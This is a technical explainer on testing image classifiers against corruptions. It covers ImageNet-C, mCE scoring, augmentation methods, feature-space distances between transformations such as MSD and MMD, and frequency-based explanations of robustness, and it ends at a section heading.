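# Testing image classifiers on corruptions unlike those in the standard benchmarks

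## What does a standard image corruption benchmark measure?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on photographs with known labels and test it on photographs it was not trained on. ImageNet, the best-known collection of such photographs, has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection that suits quick experiments, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, and each image is 32 by 32 pixels.

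Image classifiers are usually tested on photographs much like the ones they were trained on. In practice, a camera may add grain in dim light, a lens may be out of focus, or a phone may compress a picture before sending it. Such changes, called corruptions, alter the appearance of an image but not what it shows. Classifiers often handle them poorly, though people cope well with most of them. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) cites an error rate for modern classifiers of 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test images and 64% on corrupted copies of them. A corruption benchmark is a fixed set of such copies, which lets researchers compare classifiers.

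### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and natural shifts

The standard definition of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For a classifier f and a set of corruptions C, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

The benchmark draws a photograph x with correct label y and a corruption c from C, applies c to x, and measures how often the classifier still gives the correct label. This is an average over corruptions.

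Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst case. An adversarial perturbation also leaves the content of an image alone, but an attacker designs it for a particular classifier by searching for a tiny change to the pixels that produces a wrong answer. The change is often invisible to people. Corruptions are usually visible, and they don't depend on the classifier being tested.

Training against adversarial perturbations does not reliably improve accuracy on corrupted images. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared a normally trained ResNet-50 classifier with one trained on adversarial examples. The normally trained network classified 39.2% of corrupted ImageNet photographs correctly, and the adversarially trained one 29.1%. Two earlier studies on smaller images had reported that adversarial methods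 can help, so the effect may depend on the dataset.

In a natural distribution shift, the images are new photographs taken under different conditions, such as in another country or with a different camera, rather than edited copies of existing ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) describes ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of classifiers, although a later analysis put the drop at only 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new set was collected. As this disagreement illustrates, several things change at once in a natural shift, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered accuracy. With an artificial corruption, the experimenter has the clean original of every image and knows exactly what changed.

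### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. They sorted the corruptions into four families and added one extra corruption per family so that researchers could tune a method without using the 15 test corruptions.

| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for validation |
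|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light. Impulse noise, a scattering of wrongly coloured pixels, can result from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves rapidly toward an object. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation, so that each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. Not everyone sorts the corruptions into the same families. *Larger is not Better*, a survey by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues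 (2023), counts brightness as digital.

CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for small images, with the same 15 corruptions and five severities applied to the CIFAR-10 test set.

### The score, and why published scores do not line up

The corruption error of a classifier is the percentage of corrupted images that it misclassifies, averaged over the five severities. Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the error of a reference network, AlexNet, on the same corruption, and then average over all 15. The result is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

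$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here E with subscripts s and c is the error rate at severity s of corruption c. Authors usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores exactly 100. Lower scores are better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark had only two corruptions, fog and brightness. On fog, a classifier gets 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of the images wrong at the five severities, and AlexNet gets 60, 75, 80, 90 and 95% wrong. The averages are 50% and 80%, so the ratio is 0.625. On brightness, the classifier averages 25% and AlexNet 50%, so the ratio is 0.5. The mCE is the mean of the two ratios times 100, which is 56.25. The plain average of the classifier's two corruption errors is 37.5%. A second classifier with errors of 40% on fog and 35% on brightness has the same plain average, but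 its mCE is 60, because dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to mistakes on the corruptions that AlexNet handles well.

An mCE and a raw corruption error are therefore different quantities, and papers report both. Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 68.4 for a ResNet-50 trained with their AugMix method. Rusak and colleagues tested the published AugMix network and reported an accuracy of 48.3%, a raw error of 51.7%. Comparing 68.4 with 51.7 would wrongly suggest an improvement of almost 17 points. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) uses raw errors throughout. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues use mCE on ImageNet-C and raw error on CIFAR-10-C.

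Even two figures labelled mCE may be calculated differently. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives two versions. One divides by AlexNet's error and uses the images as Hendrycks and Dietterich released them, as lightly compressed JPEG files. The other divides by the error of the team's own baseline network and uses 12 corruptions without the extra compression. The same trained network scores 0.714 on the first and 0.872 on the second.

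Both mCE and raw error mix robustness with plain accuracy, because a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on foggy ones too. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE of 76.7 in the original benchmark is also better than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a "relative mCE", subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, meaning its error rose slightly more under corruption than AlexNet's did. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs. Some later definitions also compare corrupted performance with clean performance. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) counts a network as robust to a corruption when its performance on corrupted images is close to its performance on clean ones. Most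 published comparisons still use mCE or raw error, so the clean error is worth checking alongside them.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training a classifier on randomly altered copies of the training images. The idea, as Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) explain in *AutoAugment*, is to teach the network which changes leave the label alone: a cat flipped left to right is still a cat. Random flips and crops are the default on ImageNet, and a network trained with only the default augmentation usually serves as the baseline. Six more elaborate methods come up repeatedly in work on ImageNet-C:

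- AutoAugment uses a search algorithm to choose which image operations to apply, how often and how strongly, according to the accuracy they produce on held-out clean images.
- AugMix sends an image through several short chains of random operations, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions.
- Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the image.
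- Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repaints each training image in the style of a random painting, so that surface texture no longer gives away the class.
- ANT, short for adversarial noise training, trains a second network to generate the noise that causes the classifier the most errors, while the classifier trains on that noise.
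- DeepAugment, from Hendrycks and colleagues in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, passes an image through a network built for another job, such as raising image resolution, after random changes to that network's internal workings.

Several of these are still standard baselines. For example, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) includes AugMix and DeepAugment in its tests on corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual domain.

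### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Augmentation also makes it easy to cheat, because anyone who knows that fog is in the test can add fog to the training images and score well on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly when they have done so. They warn that such training would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. They wanted to measure performance on novel corruptions, and they compare this with how easily people adapt to a new Instagram filter. Wang and colleagues restate the rule in their survey as a condition of unbiased evaluation.

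Some evidence supported this concern. In earlier experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, networks tuned on one type of blur did not generalise to other blurs. A network could therefore score well on a corruption from its training set and still fail on a similar one.

The rule is awkward to apply because it forbids particular corruptions and permits everything else. To follow it in AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, along with one that blanks out a square of the image, and used no noise or blur. Yet Rusak and colleagues point out that a remaining operation, posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look like JPEG compression. Lopes and colleagues removed the overlapping contrast and colour operations when they trained with AutoAugment, but called the process "imperfect" because other operations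 might still be correlated with the test corruptions. The rule also permits any additional training photographs, even though blur and compression are common in the web-scale collections used to train recent models.

Some researchers report a second score that leaves out corruptions that resemble those used in training. Patch Gaussian overlaps with the noise family, so Lopes and colleagues also scored it without the noise corruptions. Relative to a baseline of 1.00, their ResNet-50 had an mCE of 0.872 with the noise corruptions and 0.969 without them, so most of the gain came from noise. Rusak and colleagues found more improvement on other corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength raised accuracy on the 12 corruptions outside the noise family from 42.3% to 47.1%. Robustness can therefore extend beyond the corruption used in training, but how far seems to vary a good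 deal with the method and its settings.

The four validation corruptions do little to show whether a method can handle unfamiliar corruptions because, as Mintun and colleagues observe, they look much like the test corruptions. For example, they include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, while the test set has other types of noise and blur. A method that does well on both sets may only be good at handling these kinds of corruption.

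Most people who use the benchmark want to know how a classifier will handle other corruptions, such as glare, a scratched lens, or a photo filter that does not exist yet. Hendrycks and Dietterich thought the benchmark could help with this, writing that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". In their definition, C stands for the corruptions that a classifier might meet in the world, and the benchmark's 15 corruptions stand in for C. But they chose those 15 by hand, and 15 is a small sample for this purpose, no matter how many photographs or severities the benchmark includes.

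The step also assumes that the training images contained nothing equivalent to the test corruptions, but removing those corruptions by name does not guarantee this. If augmentation mostly helps with corruptions that resemble it, a method could cut its error sharply on the 15 known corruptions and barely improve on a new one. Mintun and colleagues tested this possibility with ImageNet-C-bar, a second benchmark of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike the first 15.

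## How can the similarity of two image transformations be measured?

Mintun and colleagues needed a numerical measure of how similar two image transformations are, both to find corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C and to check whether training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Augmentations and corruptions are both transformations, since each takes in an image and returns an altered one. Their names and code are a poor guide to their similarity. For example, shifting an image sideways doesn't blur it, but an average of several shifted copies looks a lot like motion blur.

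One way to measure the similarity of two image transformations is to treat each as a point and calculate the distance between the points. The coordinates come from a trained image classifier.

### Why pixel differences would not do

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and add up the squared differences. The total only loosely tracks how different the images look. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the well-known example of blur, which changes the look of an image a great deal but its pixel values only slightly. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) describes two altered copies of one photograph, one brightened and one blurred, that have equal pixel error. People rated the brightened copy 4.4 out of 5 and the blurred copy 1.2.

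The size of a pixel change also does not determine whether the image still shows the same thing. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel. The image still showed a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change in saturation, but the fourth alteration made it show something else.

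Pixel differences are also a poor measure of similarity for random corruptions. If two copies of a photograph each receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, they look equally grainy, but the typical pixel difference between them is √2σ, about 1.4 times the difference between either copy and the clean original. A noisy copy therefore counts as more similar to the clean original than to another noisy copy. Averaging each pixel's change over many images makes the measure worse. Noise raises a pixel about as often as it lowers it, so the average change is close to zero, and even heavy noise would count as almost no change.

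### From comparing images to comparing transformations

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, or features, for the next layer to work with. Zhang and colleagues found that distances between these features follow human judgements better than pixel differences do, even when the network has only learned to label photographs. Their measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), runs two images x and x′ through the same network and compares the features at several layers:

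$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(u_{l,p}-v_{l,p}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Here u and v are the features of the two images at layer l and position p, rescaled to a common length, and N is the number of positions in that layer. The weights w set how much each feature counts. Setting them all to 1 gives a distance that doesn't use human judgements, but Zhang and colleagues also fitted the weights to such judgements.

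Mintun and colleagues adapted this idea from images to transformations, in four steps:

1. Train a classifier with only the default augmentation for its dataset. For CIFAR-10 they used a WideResNet-40-2, a common network for small images.
2. Draw a random set of training images and keep the same set for every transformation.
3. Run each image through the classifier twice, once unaltered and once after the transformation. Each time, record the last hidden layer, which is the final set of features before the classifier scores the possible labels.
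4. Subtract the features of the unaltered image from those of the altered one, and average the result over all the images.

The average is the position of the transformation t:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathbb{D}_S}\left[\hat{f}(t(x))-\hat{f}(x)\right]$$

Here f̂ is the features in the last hidden layer, and 𝔻_S is the fixed set of images. The space that contains these points is called the transform feature space, and the distance between two transformations is the straight-line distance between their points.

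The f̂(x) terms only ensure that a transformation that leaves every image unchanged sits at zero. They don't affect distances, because the images are the same for every transformation and the terms cancel when one point is subtracted from another. Keeping the images fixed matters more. Otherwise, two transformations might seem to differ only because one was applied to more pictures of dogs.

Step 1 rules out extra augmentation because it would distort the space. For example, a classifier trained on noisy images learns to produce similar features for an image with and without noise. Noise would then tend to land near zero, and the distances would depend on the classifier's training as well as the transformations.

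This measure is cruder than LPIPS. Mintun and colleagues used one layer instead of several for simplicity, and the measure has no weights fitted to human judgements. It also averages over images, so if a transformation shifts the features of different photographs in different directions, the average shift can be close to zero.

Some of the measure's results look wrong. Distances to the brightness corruption poorly predict how well classifiers perform on it. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies a lot between photographs, and that the features they used may represent it badly. They also found a large distance between impulse noise and a new corruption called blue noise sample, although the two are similar in concept. The measure may separate them because one scatters bright pixels over the image and the other scatters dark ones.

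### Two distances: MSD and MMD

An augmentation scheme usually consists of many transformations. AugMix, for example, draws new random operations for every image, so it corresponds to a cloud of points. A random corruption such as fog also corresponds to a cloud, though usually a tighter one. Mintun and colleagues use two of the several ways to measure the distance between two clouds.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the averages of the two clouds. With α for the average of f over the scheme's augmentations and γ for the average of f over the corruption's random instances, it is

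$$\text{MMD}=\left\lVert \alpha-\gamma\right\rVert$$

In statistics, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) refers to a wider family of distances. The very simple version used here compares only the averages of two clouds of points, so it is zero when the averages match, even if one cloud is far more spread out than the other.

The minimal sample distance (MSD) also starts from the average of the corruption, but it measures to the nearest augmentation in a finite sample a₁, …, aₙ from the scheme:

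$$\text{MSD}=\min_{1\le i\le n}\left\lVert f(a_i)-\gamma\right\rVert$$

The two can rank augmentation schemes in opposite orders. Take an invented example in two dimensions, with the average of the corruption at (4, 0):

| Scheme | Samples | Average of the samples | MSD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at (0, 6), one at (4, 1) | (0.4, 5.5) | 1 | 6.6 |
| B | Ten at (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

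Scheme A's nearest sample, (4, 1), is 1 away from the corruption, but its other nine samples pull its average √(3.6² + 5.5²), or about 6.6, away. Scheme B's samples are all in one place, so its nearest sample and its average are both 2 away. Scheme A is therefore closer to the corruption by MSD, which uses the nearest sample, but scheme B is much closer by MMD, which uses the average.

A broad scheme can be near every corruption by MSD but far from all of them by MMD. Suppose four corruptions have averages at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), and a scheme has one sample at each of (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each corruption's average is then 1 away from the nearest sample, but the scheme's average is (0, 0), which is 4 away from each corruption's average.

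Which distance is more useful depends on how networks learn. The average of the scheme should matter if a network needs to see a kind of corruption often to cope with it, but the nearest sample should matter more if a few examples are enough. Mintun and colleagues expected the nearest sample to matter more, since networks can often memorise rare training examples. In a small experiment to check this, they trained networks on impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the MMD rose in a straight line, while the MSD and the test error both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

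The straight line follows from the definition. If a fraction q of the training samples are impulse noise, the average of the mixture lies on the line between the averages of the two corruptions, and its distance from impulse noise is (1 − q) times the distance between them. The MSD behaves differently because a single impulse noise sample is enough to keep it low. If each of 100,000 samples has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being impulse noise, the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 22,000.

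The MSD also has weaknesses. It gives almost the same value to a scheme that produces a useful augmentation half the time and one that produces it once in 100,000 images, though a network may well not learn equally from both. Drawing more samples can only lower the MSD, so a fair comparison between schemes needs the same number of samples from each. Because the MSD represents a corruption by its average, it may be misleading for a corruption so varied that few instances lie near that average. Mintun and colleagues limit this last problem by calculating the distance separately for each of a corruption's five severities and averaging the results.

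The MSD is also asymmetric, since it takes the nearest point on one side and the average on the other. This makes it suitable for comparing a broad augmentation scheme with a narrow corruption. Mintun and colleagues used MMD to compare corruptions with each other when choosing those for ImageNet-C-bar.

### Sample sizes, noise and a second network

On CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues computed the MSD from 100 images, 100 random instances of each corruption and 100,000 sampled augmentations. They also took 100 pairs of an augmentation and a corruption and measured each distance 100 times, drawing new images and corruption instances each time. The standard deviation was about 5% of the mean distance, so gaps of a few percent between schemes mean little. The 5% does not include variation from drawing a different set of 100,000 augmentations, because the augmentation in each pair stayed the same.

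ImageNet photographs are more varied, so for that dataset they used 10,000 images, each with its own randomly drawn corruption instance, and extracted the features with a ResNet-50.

The results could also depend on which classifier supplies the features, because the original one was a WideResNet, like the networks whose errors the MSD was meant to predict. To check this, the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis with features from VGG-19, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, and predicted the errors of the same WideResNets on each of the 15 corruptions. The prediction was slightly weaker for 13 corruptions, equal for frost and slightly better for impulse noise. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, fell from 0.67 to 0.61. With both networks, the three weakest results were for brightness,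 JPEG compression and pixelation.

This suggests that the space reflects more than the quirks of one architecture. The check is fairly narrow, though, because both networks are convolutional and were trained on the same small images. It also compares how well the distances predict errors, so individual distances could still differ between the two networks.

### Does the distance match human perception?

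Mintun and colleagues call their distance a measure of perceptual similarity, but they compute it entirely from a classifier, so it may not match what people see. The best evidence on whether it does comes from studies of similar feature distances.

Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They scored each similarity measure by how often it agreed with an individual answer. Because people often disagree, a typical person would score only 73.9%. Pixel differences scored 63.2%, while features from three classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% without being fitted to human answers. The classifier features therefore closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between pixel differences and people.

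Replacing the WideResNet with a stronger modern classifier would not necessarily bring the transform feature space closer to human vision. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained 722 networks on ImageNet and scored them on the same human answers. Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy until networks labelled about 20 to 40% of the low-resolution test images correctly, then fell. A ResNet with 6 layers scored 69.1% and one with 200 layers scored 67.6%, although the larger network was a much more accurate classifier. Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including lower sensitivity to distortions, but none fully accounted for the pattern.

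Saini and colleagues compared many distances with human ratings from four databases of distorted photographs. The figures below are rank correlations with those ratings.

| Distance | How it works | TID2013 database | Mean of four databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel error | 0.687 | 0.760 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | Network features, weights fitted to human judgements | 0.670 | 0.802 |
| DISTS | Statistics of network features, fitted to human judgements | 0.818 | 0.900 |
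| VSI | Hand-designed, compares maps of what stands out in an image | 0.895 | 0.915 |
| JLD | Early network features, weighted by their effect on the output | 0.877 | 0.926 |

LPIPS matched human ratings better than pixel error on average but slightly worse on TID2013, which has the widest range of distortions among the older databases. A hand-designed measure did better than both of the fitted network distances in the table. So using network features does not guarantee a good match with human ratings, and the match depends heavily on which features are used and how.

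Two studies suggest that the end of a network may not be the best place to measure distortions. Saini and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. On TID2013, its final output reached a correlation of 0.742 with human ratings, and its early features reached 0.784. Keeping only the directions in the early features that most influenced the output raised this to 0.850. They argue that late features pick out the changes that matter but have lost much of the spatial detail that distortions affect. Kumar and colleagues found that later layers of ResNets generally matched human judgments better than earlier ones, though the third of the four stages they compared did best. However, averaging features over the whole image, which a WideResNet does before its last hidden layer, slightly improved the match in their tests.

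All these ratings measure how far a distorted image is from its original, or which of two distorted images is closer to it. This is like measuring a point's distance from the origin in the transform feature space. A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions depends instead on the distance between corruptions, and two corruptions can damage an image equally without looking alike.

The closest human evidence comes from Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They showed corrupted photographs to 7,718 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. For each of 14 corruptions, they plotted accuracy against the amount of visible damage. The curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were those for five kinds of blur, including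 glass blur. Networks, however, performed better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise when the damage was severe.

People and classifiers seem to disagree about glass blur. Shen and colleagues' participants responded to it as they did to other blurs. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments it behaved more like noise, and Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise, was close to it. They think this is because glass blur shuffles pixels at random. The comparison is indirect, since similar accuracy curves do not prove that two corruptions look alike. But it suggests that "perceptually dissimilar" should not be read as "different to a human observer".

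The transform feature space is more accurately described as measuring how similar transformations are to a classifier. Its disagreement with human perception may be an advantage for predicting classifier errors. A perfect model of human vision might group glass blur with the other blurs and miss its resemblance to noise, which is what matters to the network. The overlapping score, a later alternative, goes further in this direction. It uses no features and compares corruptions by how much robustness to one carries over to the other.

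Checking against human judgments directly would be fairly quick. Shen and colleagues describe a simple test in which participants see corrupted images and judge whether the same corruption was applied to them. They report that each pair of corruptions takes less than a minute to test. At that rate, comparing the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar with the 15 in ImageNet-C would take about two and a half hours. The test would only identify pairs that people cannot tell apart, so grading how different the remaining pairs look would require similarity ratings.

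## Do models score well because their training images resemble the test corruptions?

Training images can resemble a test corruption even when that corruption is excluded from training. Mintun and colleagues showed this with a small experiment on motion blur. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with random versions of one basic transformation. As in AugMix, they overlaid several altered copies of every training image. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric transformations still did much better on it than a network trained on clean images. Colour transformations brought no gain.

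Overlaying the copies explains the difference. If a scheme averages five copies of a photograph, shifted sideways by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels, each pixel becomes the average of five neighbours in a row. This is the same as a horizontal motion blur five pixels long. Copies that differ only in colour still line up at the edges of objects, so averaging them leaves the picture sharp.

### The test with 512 augmentation schemes

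To test whether the pattern holds for other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built augmentation schemes from the nine basic operations of AugMix. Five of these are geometric (rotation, and shifts and shears in two directions) and four change colours. Each subset of the nine is one scheme, which gives 2⁹ = 512 in total. They trained a WideResNet-40-2 with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For each scheme and corruption, they also calculated the MSD, which is the distance from the average of the corruption to the nearest sampled augmentation.

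If similarity matters, schemes with a small MSD to a corruption should have a low error on it. The rank correlations across the 512 schemes were:

| Family | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | Motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, glass 0.69 |
| Weather | Fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG compression 0.33 |

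The correlation exceeds 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and is weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. MMD, the distance between averages, generally predicted error poorly, as Mintun and colleagues had expected.

Individual operations had the effects one would guess from looking at the images. Solarize, which inverts some pixel values, and impulse noise both put bright pixels where they don't belong. Adding solarize to an augmentation scheme greatly reduced its distance to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts instead brought the scheme much closer to motion blur, with little change in its distance to impulse noise.

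Three published methods, AutoAugment, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, mostly followed the same trend as the 512 schemes. Mintun and colleagues left in the operations that overlap with the benchmark so that they could treat obvious and hidden similarities alike. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, and AutoAugment, which includes contrast and blurring operations, was close to contrast and defocus blur. AutoAugment's distance to fog, however, did not predict its error on fog.

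### Is similarity the cause?

More varied training images could lower both MSD and error, even if resemblance to the corruptions isn't what reduces the error. A scheme with more operations produces more varied images, so its nearest sample is likely to be closer to any given corruption, and the variety might also make the network better in some general way. The 512 schemes are also not fully independent, because they differ only in which of the same nine operations they include. If solarize helped with impulse noise for some reason other than resemblance, all 256 schemes that contain it would add to the correlation.

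Variety alone can't explain the motion blur experiment, though, where every scheme used a single type of transformation and only the geometric ones helped. Experiments that change the training images directly give better evidence. In one of these, the mixing test described earlier, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. This shows how few examples a network needs, but not whether learning carries over to similar corruptions, because the training and test corruptions were the same.

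Another experiment with AugMix comes closer to isolating the effect of similarity. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random AugMix transformations and sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. They spread the matches evenly across corruptions and severities, so the first 75 transformations on the list were the closest to each of the 15 corruptions at each of the five severities. They then trained networks on a fixed set of transformations taken from the near end of the list, the far end, or at random.

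An ordinary training run draws about 5 million different AugMix transformations, but training on around 1,000 random ones gave the same error. With the transformations most similar to the test corruptions, about 100 were enough to beat full AugMix by roughly 1 percentage point. Training on the most dissimilar ones raised the error by about 5 points.

So including some training images that resemble the test corruptions helps a network considerably, but making them more frequent helps little. Mintun and colleagues conclude that adding transformations aimed at other corruptions is worthwhile, even if the ones that help with the first set become rarer. Dissimilarity may not account for all 5 points, since the transformations at the far end of the list could also be more extreme or less varied. But all the networks in this experiment used the same basic operations, so the result is harder to attribute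 to other causes than the correlations are.

### An independent test

Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *PRIME* with a different augmentation method. PRIME applies random filters, smooth random warps and random colour changes, but no noise, and mixes the results with the original image. To see what each component contributes, they trained ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The figures are the percentages of corrupted images that each network classified correctly.

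| Training transformations | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Filters | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| Warps | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Colour changes | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 |
| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 |

Warps helped most with blur, and colour changes helped most with noise. PRIME's colour changes can make a smooth surface grainy by turning two nearly identical shades into very different ones. Modas and colleagues found that mixed colour changes looked like the noise corruptions and mixed warps looked like zoom blur.

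Modas and colleagues also measured the resemblance between training images and test corruptions. They made 100 augmented copies of each of 1,000 photographs and found the copy nearest to each corrupted version of the same photograph, using features from a network trained without labels. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the unaltered photographs, 17.5 for AugMix copies and 7.7 for PRIME copies. On the corrupted images of the 100-class test, AugMix was 60.7% accurate and PRIME 71.6%. Two methods are too few to establish a trend, and Modas and colleagues say only that the similarity "may explain" PRIME's better results. But they used a different feature network from Mintun and colleagues and compared individual images instead of averages, so the agreement between the two studies does not depend on the details of Mintun and colleagues' measure.

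### The frequency explanation

An earlier explanation concerns the scale of the detail that a corruption changes. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as the gradual shading of a sky, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as grain and sharp edges. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked why training with Gaussian noise helps with some corruptions and harms performance on others. For an image X and a corruption C, they calculated the share of the change that lies in the high frequencies:

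$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Noise has a relatively high share of these frequencies, while fog and contrast mostly change low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues tested the networks by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same strength. A normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the lowest ones. They concluded that such training makes a network rely on broad patterns instead of fine detail, which leaves it vulnerable to corruptions that alter those patterns.

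Their results on CIFAR-10-C fit this account. The last column comes from a further experiment, in which they trained on all the corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test corruption | Normal training | Gaussian noise | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 90.2 |
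| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 88.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 90.2 |

Gaussian noise improved accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression, two of the three corruptions whose errors MSD predicts poorly. Frequency may therefore capture something that distance in the transform feature space misses. The table also suggests that the result on brightness is weak because augmentation schemes have little room to differ. A normally trained network classifies 96.3% of clean images correctly, and this corruption barely affects it.

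The similarity and frequency explanations overlap, because corruptions that look alike usually change similar frequencies. For example, training on all corruptions but one exposes a network both to corruptions much like the one left out and to changes across the whole range of frequencies. We would expect the large gains on shot and impulse noise under either explanation.

Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption can make a network worse at handling that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the real fog corruption fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suspect this happened because natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad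 patterns. Another possible reason is that fog noise matches fog only in the strength of each frequency, not in how the waves line up, which strongly affects what an image looks like. The MSD between fog noise and fog would be worth measuring, because a large distance would mean that similarity correctly predicts this failure and frequency does not.

Mintun and colleagues treat frequency as an influence on error separate from perceptual similarity. That seems the best reading of the evidence, since each factor explains the error on some corruptions where the other does not.

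### Changing only the normalisation statistics

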